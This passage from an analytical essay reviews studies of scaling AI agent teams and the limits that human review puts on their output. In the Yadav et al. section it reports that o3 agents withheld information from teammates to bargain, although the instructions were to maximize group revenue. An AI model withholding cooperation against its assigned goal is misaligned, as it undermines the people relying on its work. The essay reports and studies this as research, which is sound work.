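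The messages took up a lot of the budget. A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average to finish a trial, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Centralized teams needed 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to these averages in which turns grow as the number of agents to the power 1.724, so doubling the team more than triples the turns. But the averages come from different kinds of team, and with three agents each, independent teams took 11.4 turns and decentralized teams 26.1. The exponent therefore combines the effect of adding agents with the effect of having them exchange messages.

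A separate test varied the number of agents from one to nine for two Google models. Teams running the weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralized teams peaked at a smaller size, and centralized teams gained little beyond five agents.

### When no agent has all the information

A single agent in these tests could see everything it needed. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead gave each agent one slice of a data set and asked for an answer that depended on all the slices. On the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, the agents could send their local results to one collector. On the middle level, each agent mainly needed its neighbors' results, as in a running total. On the hardest tasks, such as sorting the whole data set, any agent might need information from any other. Teams of 2 to 100 agents communicated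 by direct message, broadcast or shared files. For comparison, one agent received all the data and worked alone.

With OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, teams of two agents lost 15% of the single agent's success rate on the easiest tasks, 31% on the middle level and 49% on the hardest. Teams of 50 lost 46%, 80% and 100%.

The problem grew along with the team, so those losses may not show a ceiling on team size. Every agent held a slice of the same size, so 50 agents had to deal with 25 times as much data as two. The single agent's success rate on the easiest tasks also fell, from 97% with two slices to 33% with fifty. On the middle level with fifty slices, the "80% loss" is a drop from 30% to 6%. The scoring was also strict, because every agent had to produce the complete answer, while a manager who wanted a sorted list would need only one copy.

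How the teams failed is more informative than the percentages. The agents were quite good at organizing themselves. When they had to find the largest number, for example, nearly all of them sent their results to the same agent without being told to. They were bad at using what they received. In 37% of the runs that Liu and colleagues examined, agents answered before they had heard from enough of the others, and one agent in a team of 100 did so after contacting 28. In 30%, the agents never agreed, and in 29% they had all the data and still made a mistake in the calculation. (Some runs failed in several ways.)

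Better models may lose much less when knowledge is scattered across a team. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four agents shared pointed to the wrong choice, but each agent also had private facts that pointed to the right one. For most models, groups chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, though a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, were right about 85% of the time. Liu and colleagues used a different test with much larger groups, so the two results don't form a trend. But the loss from scattered knowledge clearly depends on the model, so a figure measured on one generation of models can't be assumed to hold for the next.

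### Doubling the number of agents

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) is closer to the case of an employer adding workers, because each added agent brought its own capacity for work. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could request and send information without penalty, and their instructions were to maximize the whole group's revenue. Yadav and colleagues counted the tasks that teams of 10 and 20 agents completed in 20 rounds. They also ran a simple program that always asked for what it needed, answered every request and submitted every finished task.

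| Model | Tasks, 10 agents | Tasks, 20 agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161.0 | 292.6 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 203.6 | 1.5 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 187.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.4 | 81.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.2 | 121.4 | 1.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.2 | 108.4 | 1.7 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 73.4 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 27.0 | 2.3 |
| Simple program | 204.0 | 400.2 | 2.0 |

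Seven of the eight models got more done with 20 agents, and two more than doubled their output, though from a low base. DeepSeek-R1 was the exception, but its results varied so much between runs that its true output could have risen or fallen substantially. Gote and colleagues estimated that doubling a human open-source team multiplies its output by 1.4 to 1.56, and most of the AI teams did better than that. But the AI teams were swapping pieces of information, which is much simpler than writing software, so these results are weak evidence of how AI programmers would compare with human ones.

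Yadav and colleagues describe the result as a coordination bottleneck because a measure they call pipeline efficiency fell sharply between 10 and 20 agents, from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini. But the figures for the two team sizes don't seem to measure the same thing. For 10 agents, pipeline efficiency is the share of tasks that agents submitted once they had all the information. For 20 agents, every model's figure equals its total number of tasks divided by 400, which is roughly the most that 20 agents could complete. If the 20-agent method is used for both team sizes, the declines are modest, from 80.5% to 73.2% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 51.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini.

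In another column of the same results, the rate at which agents answered requests is 85% of the 10-agent figure for all eight models and even for the simple program. One wouldn't expect measurements to be so regular. The task totals show no such pattern, but the regularity is a reason not to rely on them too heavily.

In the runs with 10 agents, the agents often refused to help each other even though refusing gained them nothing. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as the simple program, while the weaker o3-mini managed 50%. When the software answered all requests automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it was able to do the tasks. Its agents had been withholding information to bargain with, although there was nothing to bargain for. A small bonus for sharing almost tripled o3's output. Becker and Murphy counted conflicts of interest among the coordination costs of human teams, and some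 models seem able to behave as if they had such conflicts when none exist.

### Why tokens per agent do not measure output

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested Brooks's law directly in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system, and changed only the number of agents, keeping the model, instructions and roles the same. They counted tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The number of tokens per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents (six for one application), then rose.

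The minimum in tokens per agent does not show that eight is the best size for a team of agents. This part of the study measured token use, but not how good the applications were or how long they took to build. The minimum could appear even if the extra agents contributed nothing.

Suppose that planning an application takes 64,000 tokens regardless of team size, that each agent then uses 20,000 tokens, and that communication uses another 1,000 times the square of the number of agents. With *n* agents, the tokens per agent, in thousands, are

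64/*n* + 20 + *n*

The number of tokens used per agent is lowest with eight agents, at 36,000. But one agent uses 85,000 tokens in total and eight use 288,000, so if both deliver the same application, the supposedly optimal team costs more than three times as much. The team of eight may be worth the money if it finishes in a quarter of the time or builds something much better, but tokens per agent doesn't measure speed or quality.

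The study found that total tokens kept rising with team size, so larger teams cost more per application. It can't show whether they also delivered more, so it supports neither a ceiling on output nor falling returns. In a separate comparison on five applications, a team with a coordinator implemented 85.7% of the required functions and a single coding agent implemented 82.0%. They used about the same number of tokens, but the team took a third longer. That comparison is about how to organize agents, since it did not vary team size.

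### Locks, planners and workers

Companies that build software with many agents have found that the same number of agents can get very different amounts done. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes several attempts to build software this way at Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers.

Cursor began with agents of equal rank. They used a shared file to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks, and a lock let only one agent change the file at a time. Agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it, or crashed while holding it. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting.

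This is the contention that Gunther's scalability law describes. If waiting was the only loss, then by Amdahl's law between 30% and 47% of the work was serial, and adding more agents could not have made the team much faster than three agents. Cursor had reached a limit at that point, but it came from the design of one shared file.

Cursor next replaced the lock with a system that let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if somebody else had altered the file in the meantime. This was more reliable, but the agents now made small, safe changes, and none of them took responsibility for the difficult tasks. They kept working, but the project made little progress.

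The third design divided the agents into planners and workers. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and they could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker took one task, finished it and submitted the result without talking to other workers. At the end of each cycle, another agent decided whether to continue. Hundreds of agents worked on the same code at once, and in close to a week they wrote a web browser of more than a million lines. Cursor also tried an integrator to check quality and resolve conflicts between changes, but dropped it because it held up the other agents. The workers could resolve conflicts themselves.

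The browser shows that hundreds of agents can work on one program without stalling, though a million lines of code might be good or bad. Lin gives no figures for output at different team sizes, so we still don't know whether 200 agents achieve much more than 100.

A smaller project had a clearer standard of success. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini described 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler was 100,000 lines long, took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 to produce, and could compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor. Because a computer can test a compiler, we know that the agents produced something that works, but again there was no team of 8 or 32 agents for comparison.

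Anthropic's multiagent study had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, using a shared forum and code repository. As the teams grew, a smaller fraction of the agents' proposed changes made it into the main version of the game. The drop was steep for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these models proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents gave up on them.

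Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, got most of their changes accepted by hardly working together. The typical agent kept to files it had written almost entirely by itself. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent model in the test, both worked on shared files and had most of its changes accepted. Human developers in Gote and colleagues' data were less productive when they edited more of other people's code, but a few months of model development seem to have greatly reduced that penalty for AI agents.

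But acceptance is a poor measure of output, especially here, because all the games were bad. They ran at the wrong speed, and players could not make sense of the screen. The test also varied the model and the instructions along with the number of agents. It does suggest that agents are more prone than human teams to duplicating work. In an early version with 30 identical agents that started at the same moment, 18 each created a separate copy of the code under the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents with the same model and information tend to have the same idea, so many of them may set out to do the same job.

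### From dozens of agents to a thousand

The largest team covered here formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language like Lean so that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians had planned to spend years on this. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reported in September that AI agents had done it in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way.

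The agents followed an explanation of Wiles's argument from 1995, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard, who leads the human effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. They therefore knew the overall argument before they started and did not need to discover a proof.

Even so, the first attempts failed. As the project grew, the agents lost track of what they had already proved and stopped working together effectively. Code from these attempts makes up only about 7% of the substantive code in the finished proof, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026). The project recovered when it moved to a platform called Prove2Me, which keeps a shared graph linking each statement in the proof to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent can break a statement into parts or look up which parts are ready to prove. Each statement has its own file, so agents rarely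 need to edit the same file.

Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, described a second formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem at Anthropic, this time with one lead agent and 999 helpers. Instead of Prove2Me, the agents used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work.

| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
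| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Model | Similar to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Direction | A researcher | A lead agent |

In the second run, a thousand agents with a single lead finished a difficult project in little more than a day. This is strong evidence against a general rule that teams of agents break down beyond five, eight or fifty members. Spending just two minutes on each helper would have taken the lead 33 hours, longer than the entire run, so most of the coordination presumably went through the database and the proof checker.

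These figures don't show reliably how output grows with the number of agents, because the result depends on how many agents "dozens" means and on whether the two teams had the same amount of work. If the first team had 50 agents, the second was 20 times as large and the project went nine times as fast, which would imply that speed grows as the number of agents to the power 0.74. If the first team had 25, the exponent is 0.6. The second team also wrote only a third as many tokens. If that means it had only a third as much work to do, the exponent for a first team of 50 drops from 0.74 to 0.37.

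These numbers don't isolate the effect of team size, because too much else changed. The second, larger team ran on a newer model and started with 47 lemmas (smaller results used in a larger proof) that the first project had already proved. It also had a list of 60 statements to prove, the theorem and 59 milestones leading to it, so somebody had already done an important part of the planning. These advantages make the larger team look better than its size alone would justify. But it had no researcher to direct it and no platform designed for formalizing mathematics, both of which would have helped, and the net effect of all these differences is unknown.

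A useful experiment would run the same model on the same problem with the same materials, several times each with teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, and record when each team finished and how good the result was. Wu, Liang and Hu varied the number of agents in this way but counted only tokens. Anthropic varied it in the game test but had no good measure of the product.

Hardware limits can also distort the results of such an experiment. When Martin's team ran 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Someone who counted only finished proofs might have blamed coordination for these failures, but 100 perfectly coordinated agents would still have needed the memory. The 1,000 agents each had a separate virtual machine.

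### When large teams work

The successful projects had work that could be divided, and the controlled tests suggest that this matters a great deal. Using the same models and kinds of team, Kim and colleagues got a gain of 81% on financial analysis and losses of 39% to 70% on Minecraft.

Coordination overhead may be almost zero when there is enough independent work. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source programs for security flaws. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and they found new flaws at a roughly constant rate, 266 in total. Agents that searched without communicating needed about as many tokens per flaw in the parts of the code that both groups covered, so coordination made little difference to efficiency there.

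Mathematics has gone furthest, probably because proofs can be checked automatically. Once Lean accepts a lemma, any of the thousand agents can build on it without asking who proved it or whether it is right. Carlini's compiler had a similar advantage, since compiling Linux was a clear test of whether the code worked. When nobody checks the work, errors go straight into the result. In Kim and colleagues' tests, independent teams, whose agents never compared answers, scored lowest of the four kinds of team on five of the six sets of tasks. The fantasy game that 80 agents produced wasn't fun, and they had no automatic test for that.

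Large teams need shared records of the project's state, but these records can also hurt performance. Cursor's locked file was one such record, and it took away most of the team's capacity. In Liu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest of the three models, succeeded 32% of the time with shared files and 40% with broadcasts. Prove2Me's graph and the database in the 1,000-agent run had two advantages over these files. Many agents could use them at once, and an agent could find out what needed doing without reading everything the others had written.

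The evidence on whether hierarchy helps teams of agents is mixed. Cursor's project moved forward only after some agents took charge of planning. But when Anthropic made one agent the chief executive of a game-building team, it hardly affected the outcome. On the hardest tasks in Liu and colleagues' tests, teams did worse when a leader emerged, because the leader couldn't cope with all the information it received. Cursor's integrator had the same problem. A lead agent seems useful for dividing up the work, but harmful if all the finished work has to pass back through it.

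Better models have helped in nearly every comparison, though o3 shows that a model can be good at its tasks and bad at working with others. Progress has been quick. In a study Liu and colleagues published in March 2026, teams of 50 agents failed to sort a list. By November, a thousand agents had formalized one of the most famous proofs in mathematics. Better models, better tools and a more suitable problem each explain part of the difference, but the large successes had all three at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

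Several of the limits disappeared when people changed how the agents worked. Twenty agents at Cursor could do no more work than three agents until the company reorganized them, and the Fermat project was stuck until the agents had a shared graph. In the terms used earlier, these were temporary ceilings that turned into delays. These cases do not rule out falling returns.

Some of the hospital-software company's work would suit a very large team. To move its product to a new programming language, for example, it could divide the job by file and test each new part against the old one. Cursor's agents made a similar change to Cursor's own code in just over three weeks. If the hospital-software company wanted to design a fairer way to share out night shifts, its 10,000 AI workers could write thousands of proposals in a day, but no program could test which one the nurses would accept.

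## How human direction and review limit AI workers

People would have to choose among thousands of proposals for night shifts, and the hospital-software company has only 100 people. As long as people have to tell AI workers what is wanted, answer their questions and accept the results, the company's usable output is the smaller of what the agents can produce and what people can direct and check. Renting more agents increases only the amount the agents can produce.

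Suppose an agent finishes 20 tasks a week and each task needs 15 minutes of review. Each agent then needs five hours of review a week, so a reviewer working 40 hours a week can keep up with eight agents. If all 100 employees did nothing but review, they could keep up with 800 agents. The company has rented 10,000, so most of the work would go unreviewed.

If AI can reliably check 90% of the tasks, a person has to review only two tasks per agent each week. That takes half an hour, so one reviewer can keep up with 80 agents, and the 10,000 agents would need 125 reviewers instead of 1,250.

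In this example, the limit is on how many tasks a person can review. A reviewer can get through 160 a week, or cover 1,600 with the help of AI checks. If the agents become twice as fast, half as many will fill the reviewer's week. Faster AI workers avoid many of the problems of large teams, but they are still limited by human review.

Somebody also has to specify each task and answer questions about it. If that takes five minutes per task, one person can manage six agents without AI checks and 18 with them. The checks save as much review time as before, but now they only triple the number of agents one person can manage, because giving instructions has become most of the work.

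Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes several ways to save people's time. One engineering leader trained agents to collect their questions so that people could answer them all at once. Some teams have an agent whose only job is to decide which messages people see. Others have agents do less work each day than they could, so that people can keep up with reviewing it.

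### Queues near capacity

In practice a reviewer would struggle with eight agents, because a queue forms well before the reviewer runs out of time. Work arrives in bursts, and some tasks take much longer to review than others. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average wait before a review starts is

*s* × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where *s* is the average review time and ρ is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With four agents the reviewer is busy half the time, and a task waits 15 minutes. With seven agents the wait is an hour and 45 minutes. At 95% busy it is nearly five hours, and at 99% it is about three working days. With eight agents the reviewer has no spare time to catch up after a busy morning, so the queue keeps growing.

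When reviewers are below full capacity, review delays work, especially serial work. An agent that needs ten approvals in a row would spend more than two working days waiting, even if its reviewer handles only seven agents. When reviewers are at full capacity, review limits how much work agents can finish, at least until the company adds reviewers or changes its approval rules.

### Passing hard problems upward

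Organizations have long protected the time of their most knowledgeable people by sending them only the difficult cases. The economist Luis Garicano modeled this in 2000 as a knowledge hierarchy, in which workers deal with the problems they can solve and pass the rest up to a "solver". Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, added AI to the model. In their version, a worker with knowledge *z* can solve a fraction *z* of all problems, and each request for help costs the solver a fraction *h* of the time that a worker spends on a problem. One solver can therefore support

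*n* = 1 / (*h* × (1 − *z*))

workers. The review example fits this formula. An agent that finishes 20 tasks in a 40-hour week spends two hours on each, so a 15-minute review makes *h* equal to 1/8. If a person has to look at everything, *z* is 0 and *n* is 8. If 90% of tasks need no person, *n* is 80, and at 99% it is 800. Most of the gain comes from the last few percentage points of reliability.

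The comparison is imperfect because Garicano's workers know when they are stuck, while an AI agent that makes a mistake without noticing won't ask for help. A company can therefore count on a span of 80 only if something reliably picks out the 10% of tasks that need a person.

Ide and Talamàs assume that all AI agents have the same knowledge and that computing power is plentiful compared with human time. Human time then limits different things depending on the AI's role.

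When AI agents are subordinates, a person supervises them and solves some of the problems they can't. If 80 agents can each solve 90% of problems and their supervisor can solve 95%, together they solve 76 problems out of 80. The number of people limits how many such teams can exist.

But the same 80 agents would solve 72 problems with no supervisor, working as peers that do the same job as people without reporting to them. In the model, some agents always work this way when computing power is plentiful, and their output grows in proportion to their number. Running out of supervisors therefore doesn't cap total output. It only means losing the four extra problems that supervision would add per team.

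When AI is the manager, people do the work and ask the AI for help. If AI can only give advice, for technical or legal reasons, people's time again limits output, though in a different way. Each person can pursue only one problem at a time, so 100 people can solve at most 100 problems in the time one problem takes, however good the advice is. Ide and Talamàs show that some computing power then sits idle and its price falls to zero. Total output is always lower than with AI that can work on its own.

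The peer case is the most optimistic, and it depends on the model's assumption that an agent that fails to solve a problem produces nothing and does no damage. But a faulty roster that leaves a ward without nurses is much worse than no new roster. If each undetected failure does nine times as much harm as a success does good, unsupervised agents that are right 90% of the time produce no net value, and all of the team's value comes from the supervisor.

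The supply of supervisors can also change. Ide and Talamàs find that when AI agents know about as much as ordinary workers, some people move from routine work into problem solving. However, these new solvers know less than the existing ones, and the model leaves out the time the economy takes to adjust. *The Turing Valley* (2024), a related model, drops the assumption that knowledge can be ranked on a single scale. In this model, people and AI can together solve problems that neither could solve alone, but human time still limits how many human-AI teams can form.

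### One leader's attention

A reviewer with too much to check might simply spend less time on each item. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, builds a model on this idea. The leader of a research group divides one unit of attention among its projects, and each project combines that attention with execution, meaning the experiments, code and data collection. If the leader divides attention in the best way, the group's output is

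*C*^(1−β) × *X*^β

where *C* is the leader's judgment, *X* is the total amount of execution and β is between 0 and 1. In Fourie's benchmark β is 0.6, so ten times as much execution gives four times the output, and a hundred times as much gives 16 times. Returns fall steadily, but there is no ceiling.

A reviewer who needs 15 minutes per task can review only a limited number of tasks. Fourie's leader has no such limit, because the leader can spread attention as thinly as necessary and still improve every project a little. Real reviewing is somewhere in between. An experienced programmer can skim a change to the color of a button, but needs to read every line of a change to the rules on maximum shift length.

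Fourie assumed that β lies between 0.4 and 0.8 rather than estimating it from data. Over that range, a hundredfold increase in execution multiplies output by 6 to 40.

The model also predicts how many people will work in research groups. Cheaper execution lets a group take on more work, which can require more people, but AI also takes over tasks that people used to do. The number of people can therefore rise and then fall, with at most one peak. If AI can do all the execution, the leader ends up as the only human in the group.

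Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers through December 2025 and found no detectable effect of AI on team size. This result is weak evidence against the model because few researchers were using agents by then. In a survey from early 2026, only 20% of quantitative social scientists used coding agents regularly.

### Code written, reviewed and shipped

Software companies provide the best evidence on review because their systems record each step. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, colleagues review it, and someone then merges it into the main version of the code.

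Faros, in its *AI Engineering Report 2026*, analyzed two years of such records from 22,000 developers. For each team, it compared the two quarters when the team used AI least with the two when it used AI most:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Large features completed per developer | +66% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16% |
| Median wait for a first review | +157% |
| Median time in review | +442% |
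| Pull requests merged without any review | +31% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |

From these numbers, the reviewers appear to have been close to capacity. In the simple queue above, reviewers who are busy 95% of the time instead of 80% finish 19% more reviews, but the wait is almost five times as long. However, the pull requests had also become about 50% larger, which would slow reviewing even without a queue.

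Some teams bypassed review, so it was not a strict limit. More code reached the main version unchecked, and bugs increased. For those teams, part of the effect of having too few reviewers was lower quality.

These figures call for caution, partly because Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams. It had no comparison group, so its results mix the effect of AI with anything else that changed as teams adopted it. It also reported only measures with a statistically significant relationship to AI use, which leaves out whatever stayed the same. Some of its numbers are hard to reconcile. Incidents per pull request rose by 243%, while monthly incidents rose by 58%. With merges up by 16%, incidents per pull request should have risen by only about 36%, unless the two incident measures cover different companies.

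Other sources disagree about how much AI-written code gets merged. Lines reported in *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code* that AI-assisted pull requests merged at less than half the rate of human-written ones in the 2026 benchmarks of LinearB, another analytics company. But Amplifying, which tracks AI agents on GitHub, found that developers merged 87.5% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex agent in the summer of 2026. Only 2.9% of those merged had any record of a review.

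The two samples probably contain very different projects. LinearB's customers are companies with review procedures, while many GitHub projects have a single developer, who can merge code without leaving a record of having read it.

### How much more developers get done

The evaluation group METR ran the best-known experiments on whether AI makes programmers faster. In the first, from early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. They may have noticed the time they saved on writing code more than the time they lost checking it. *Balancing AI tensions*, from the software delivery research program DORA, describes engineers using the time they save on writing code to audit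 it and refine their instructions.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten returning developers (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), found a speedup of 12% on the tasks that developers expected AI to help with most, compared with 6% overall. But the tasks that AI could speed up most may never have entered the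 experiment.

The slowdown from early 2025 is out of date, and nobody should use it to predict what early AGI labor will do. METR itself believes that developers were getting more from AI by early 2026. Anthropic's agents have also improved a great deal since the second experiment began. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. (Another copy of Claude judged whether the work had succeeded.)

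More recent estimates are higher, but they rely on people's impressions or on AI judges. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. People use AI for jobs it makes quick, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data, that they would otherwise have skipped. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who know how wrong such impressions can be, reported the smallest gains.

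METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that agents reduced the time seven of its technical staff needed for agent-assisted tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13. Running several agents at once may have contributed to the larger savings. METR treats these estimates as a rough upper limit on the productivity gain.

### What the AI laboratories report

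Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code. The company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median estimate was that AI raised their output about fourfold, and the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

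METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated how much a researcher's total output would rise if they produced eight times as much code. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and code and other work can partly replace each other, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

The same calculation tests the strict version of the bottleneck argument, in which each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as thinking and reviewing. Researchers spent half their time on that other work, so even if writing code took no time, they could only double the time they spend on the rest and would have use for only twice as much code. They produced eight times as much, so either the other work is not a strict bottleneck or a lot of the additional code isn't worth much.

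Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. In METR's first experiment, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Correcting for that lowers the estimated gain to about twofold. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though colleagues at METR disagree with the method. The method also assumes that AI helps only with code, which would make the estimate too low.

Figures from OpenAI are consistent with this. Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long the work of 41 core contributors to the Codex software would have taken without AI. The share of days on which a contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. These estimates are also an upper limit on the time saved, because people would have built less without AI.

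OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes another project, in which three engineers directed Codex agents that wrote about a million lines of code in five months. The team merged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, and this rate rose as the team grew to seven. That leaves more than two hours of human time per pull request in an eight-hour day. The engineers surely did other things in that time, but 15 minutes may be too low for large changes.

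The evidence suggests that people with AI tools produce several times as much code but perhaps twice as much valuable output, which looks more like diminishing returns than a ceiling on output. But all of this evidence dates from August 2026 or earlier, and most of it describes people using AI as a tool. In Faros's data, agents opened fewer than 1% of pull requests on their own, so the data can't show what would happen if each developer had 100 AI workers.

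### Whether AI can do the reviewing

AI can review code too, but this saves human time only if people trust the AI reviews enough to stop reading the code themselves. In Faros's sample, AI agents reviewed a quarter of all pull requests, up from none in its previous sample, yet the time in review still went up.

How much AI reviewers can be trusted depends on how many mistakes they miss. Suppose one person is responsible for 80 agents that finish 1,600 tasks a week, and 10% of those tasks, or 160, contain a serious fault. An AI reviewer that misses 5% of the faults lets eight through each week, while one that misses two thirds lets through about 107.

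Anthropic has AI review every proposed change to its code. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Skilled engineers had already missed those bugs, so the reviewer presumably catches a larger share of ordinary ones. This is good evidence that AI review adds to human review, but it doesn't show whether AI can replace human reviewers.

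AI reviewers may also make the same mistakes as AI authors. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, only 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but 10% do when both miss the same faults. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence for this reason. In Ide and Talamàs's model, no firm puts an AI in charge of other AIs, because the manager would have no knowledge that its workers lack.

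That conclusion is too strong for reviewing, because a reviewer can find a mistake without knowing more than the author, by running the code or by reading it without the author's assumptions. Anthropic recommends pairing an agent that does a task with a second one that checks the work. The second agent is most useful when it has something the first did not, such as a test result or a different model's tendencies.

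Like the MIT Sloan article, Catalini and colleagues also argue that the human capacity to verify results strictly caps the value AI can create. Their argument assumes that human time and experience limit how cheap verification can get. They also expect companies to release unchecked work when that is profitable, as some teams in Faros's data seem to have done. So the cap applies to output that people have good reason to trust, and total output can exceed it.

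### When the quality of work is hard to check

For some work, easy checks almost remove the need for human reviewers, as they did for the theorem that a thousand agents formalized. Tests would do the same if the hospital-software company moved its product to a new programming language. People would still have to choose the tests, but only once rather than for every task.

The quality of other work becomes clear only later. New software for scheduling shifts may look sensible and pass every test, but cause more nurses to quit over the following year. Neither a person nor an AI can see this in the code. Waiting for such results affects how soon a company can hand reviewing over to AI, though the wait is not coordination overhead.

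Suppose the company wants to be 95% sure that no more than 1% of the tasks its AI reviewer approves are faulty. It needs to examine about 300 approved tasks and find no faults. If faults are visible right away, one person can do this in about two weeks, after which the span of control can rise. If faults take a year to appear, the check takes at least a year. The overhead of human review may therefore be mainly a delay, whose length varies a lot between kinds of work.

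The hardest cases depend on what people want. There is no correct answer to how a hospital should divide night shifts between parents of young children and older nurses. AI could predict what the nurses would accept, or interview them all at once, which would save the company's reviewers a lot of time. It would still need some of the nurses' time, and somebody would have to decide when they disagreed. The hospital could let AI decide that too, but people would then be giving up some control for speed.

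Most companies have some tasks that a computer can check and others that a person must review, and the second kind limits how many agents each person can handle. If automatic checks cover 80% of tasks and the other 20% each take a reviewer 15 minutes, one reviewer can keep up with 40 agents, and cheaper automatic checks would not raise that number. The company could keep more agents busy by giving them only work that a computer can check. But it would probably run out of valuable work of that kind before it ran out of agents, and each additional agent would then add less.

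## How fast an organization can take in new workers

Even with enough reviewers, the hospital-software company could not put 10,000 AI workers to good use on the day they arrived. The company would have to learn what the workers can do, and the workers would have to learn how the company operates. Researchers have studied both problems in firms that grow by hiring people. Most of this research is about how fast a firm can grow, not how large it can get, so it is mainly evidence about delays in putting new workers to use.

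### Knowing what to do with new workers

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new information, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. In one study they cited, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. Similarly, firms that do their own research are better at using research done elsewhere.

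Absorptive capacity therefore builds on itself. A firm that stops learning about a fast-moving field may never catch up, partly because it can no longer tell which developments matter. The same is probably true of firms learning to use AI workers. If the hospital-software company's programmers have used coding agents for a year, they know which jobs to hand over and what instructions work. A rival without that experience might have its new AI workers write reports that nobody needs.

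Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could quickly acquire the knowledge it needs by hiring people, paying consultants or buying another company. Much of that knowledge is specific to the firm, such as its procedures, its customers' habits and who knows what, and a lot of it is unwritten. They cite Lee and Allen's finding that new technical staff take considerable time to integrate, especially if they develop products or processes.

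An early AGI worker would know a lot about programming, labor law and hospitals in general, and could explain to the company how to use it. But it would not know why the company gave up its old method of assigning night shifts, or which customer must never get an update on a Monday.

### Penrose's limit on growth

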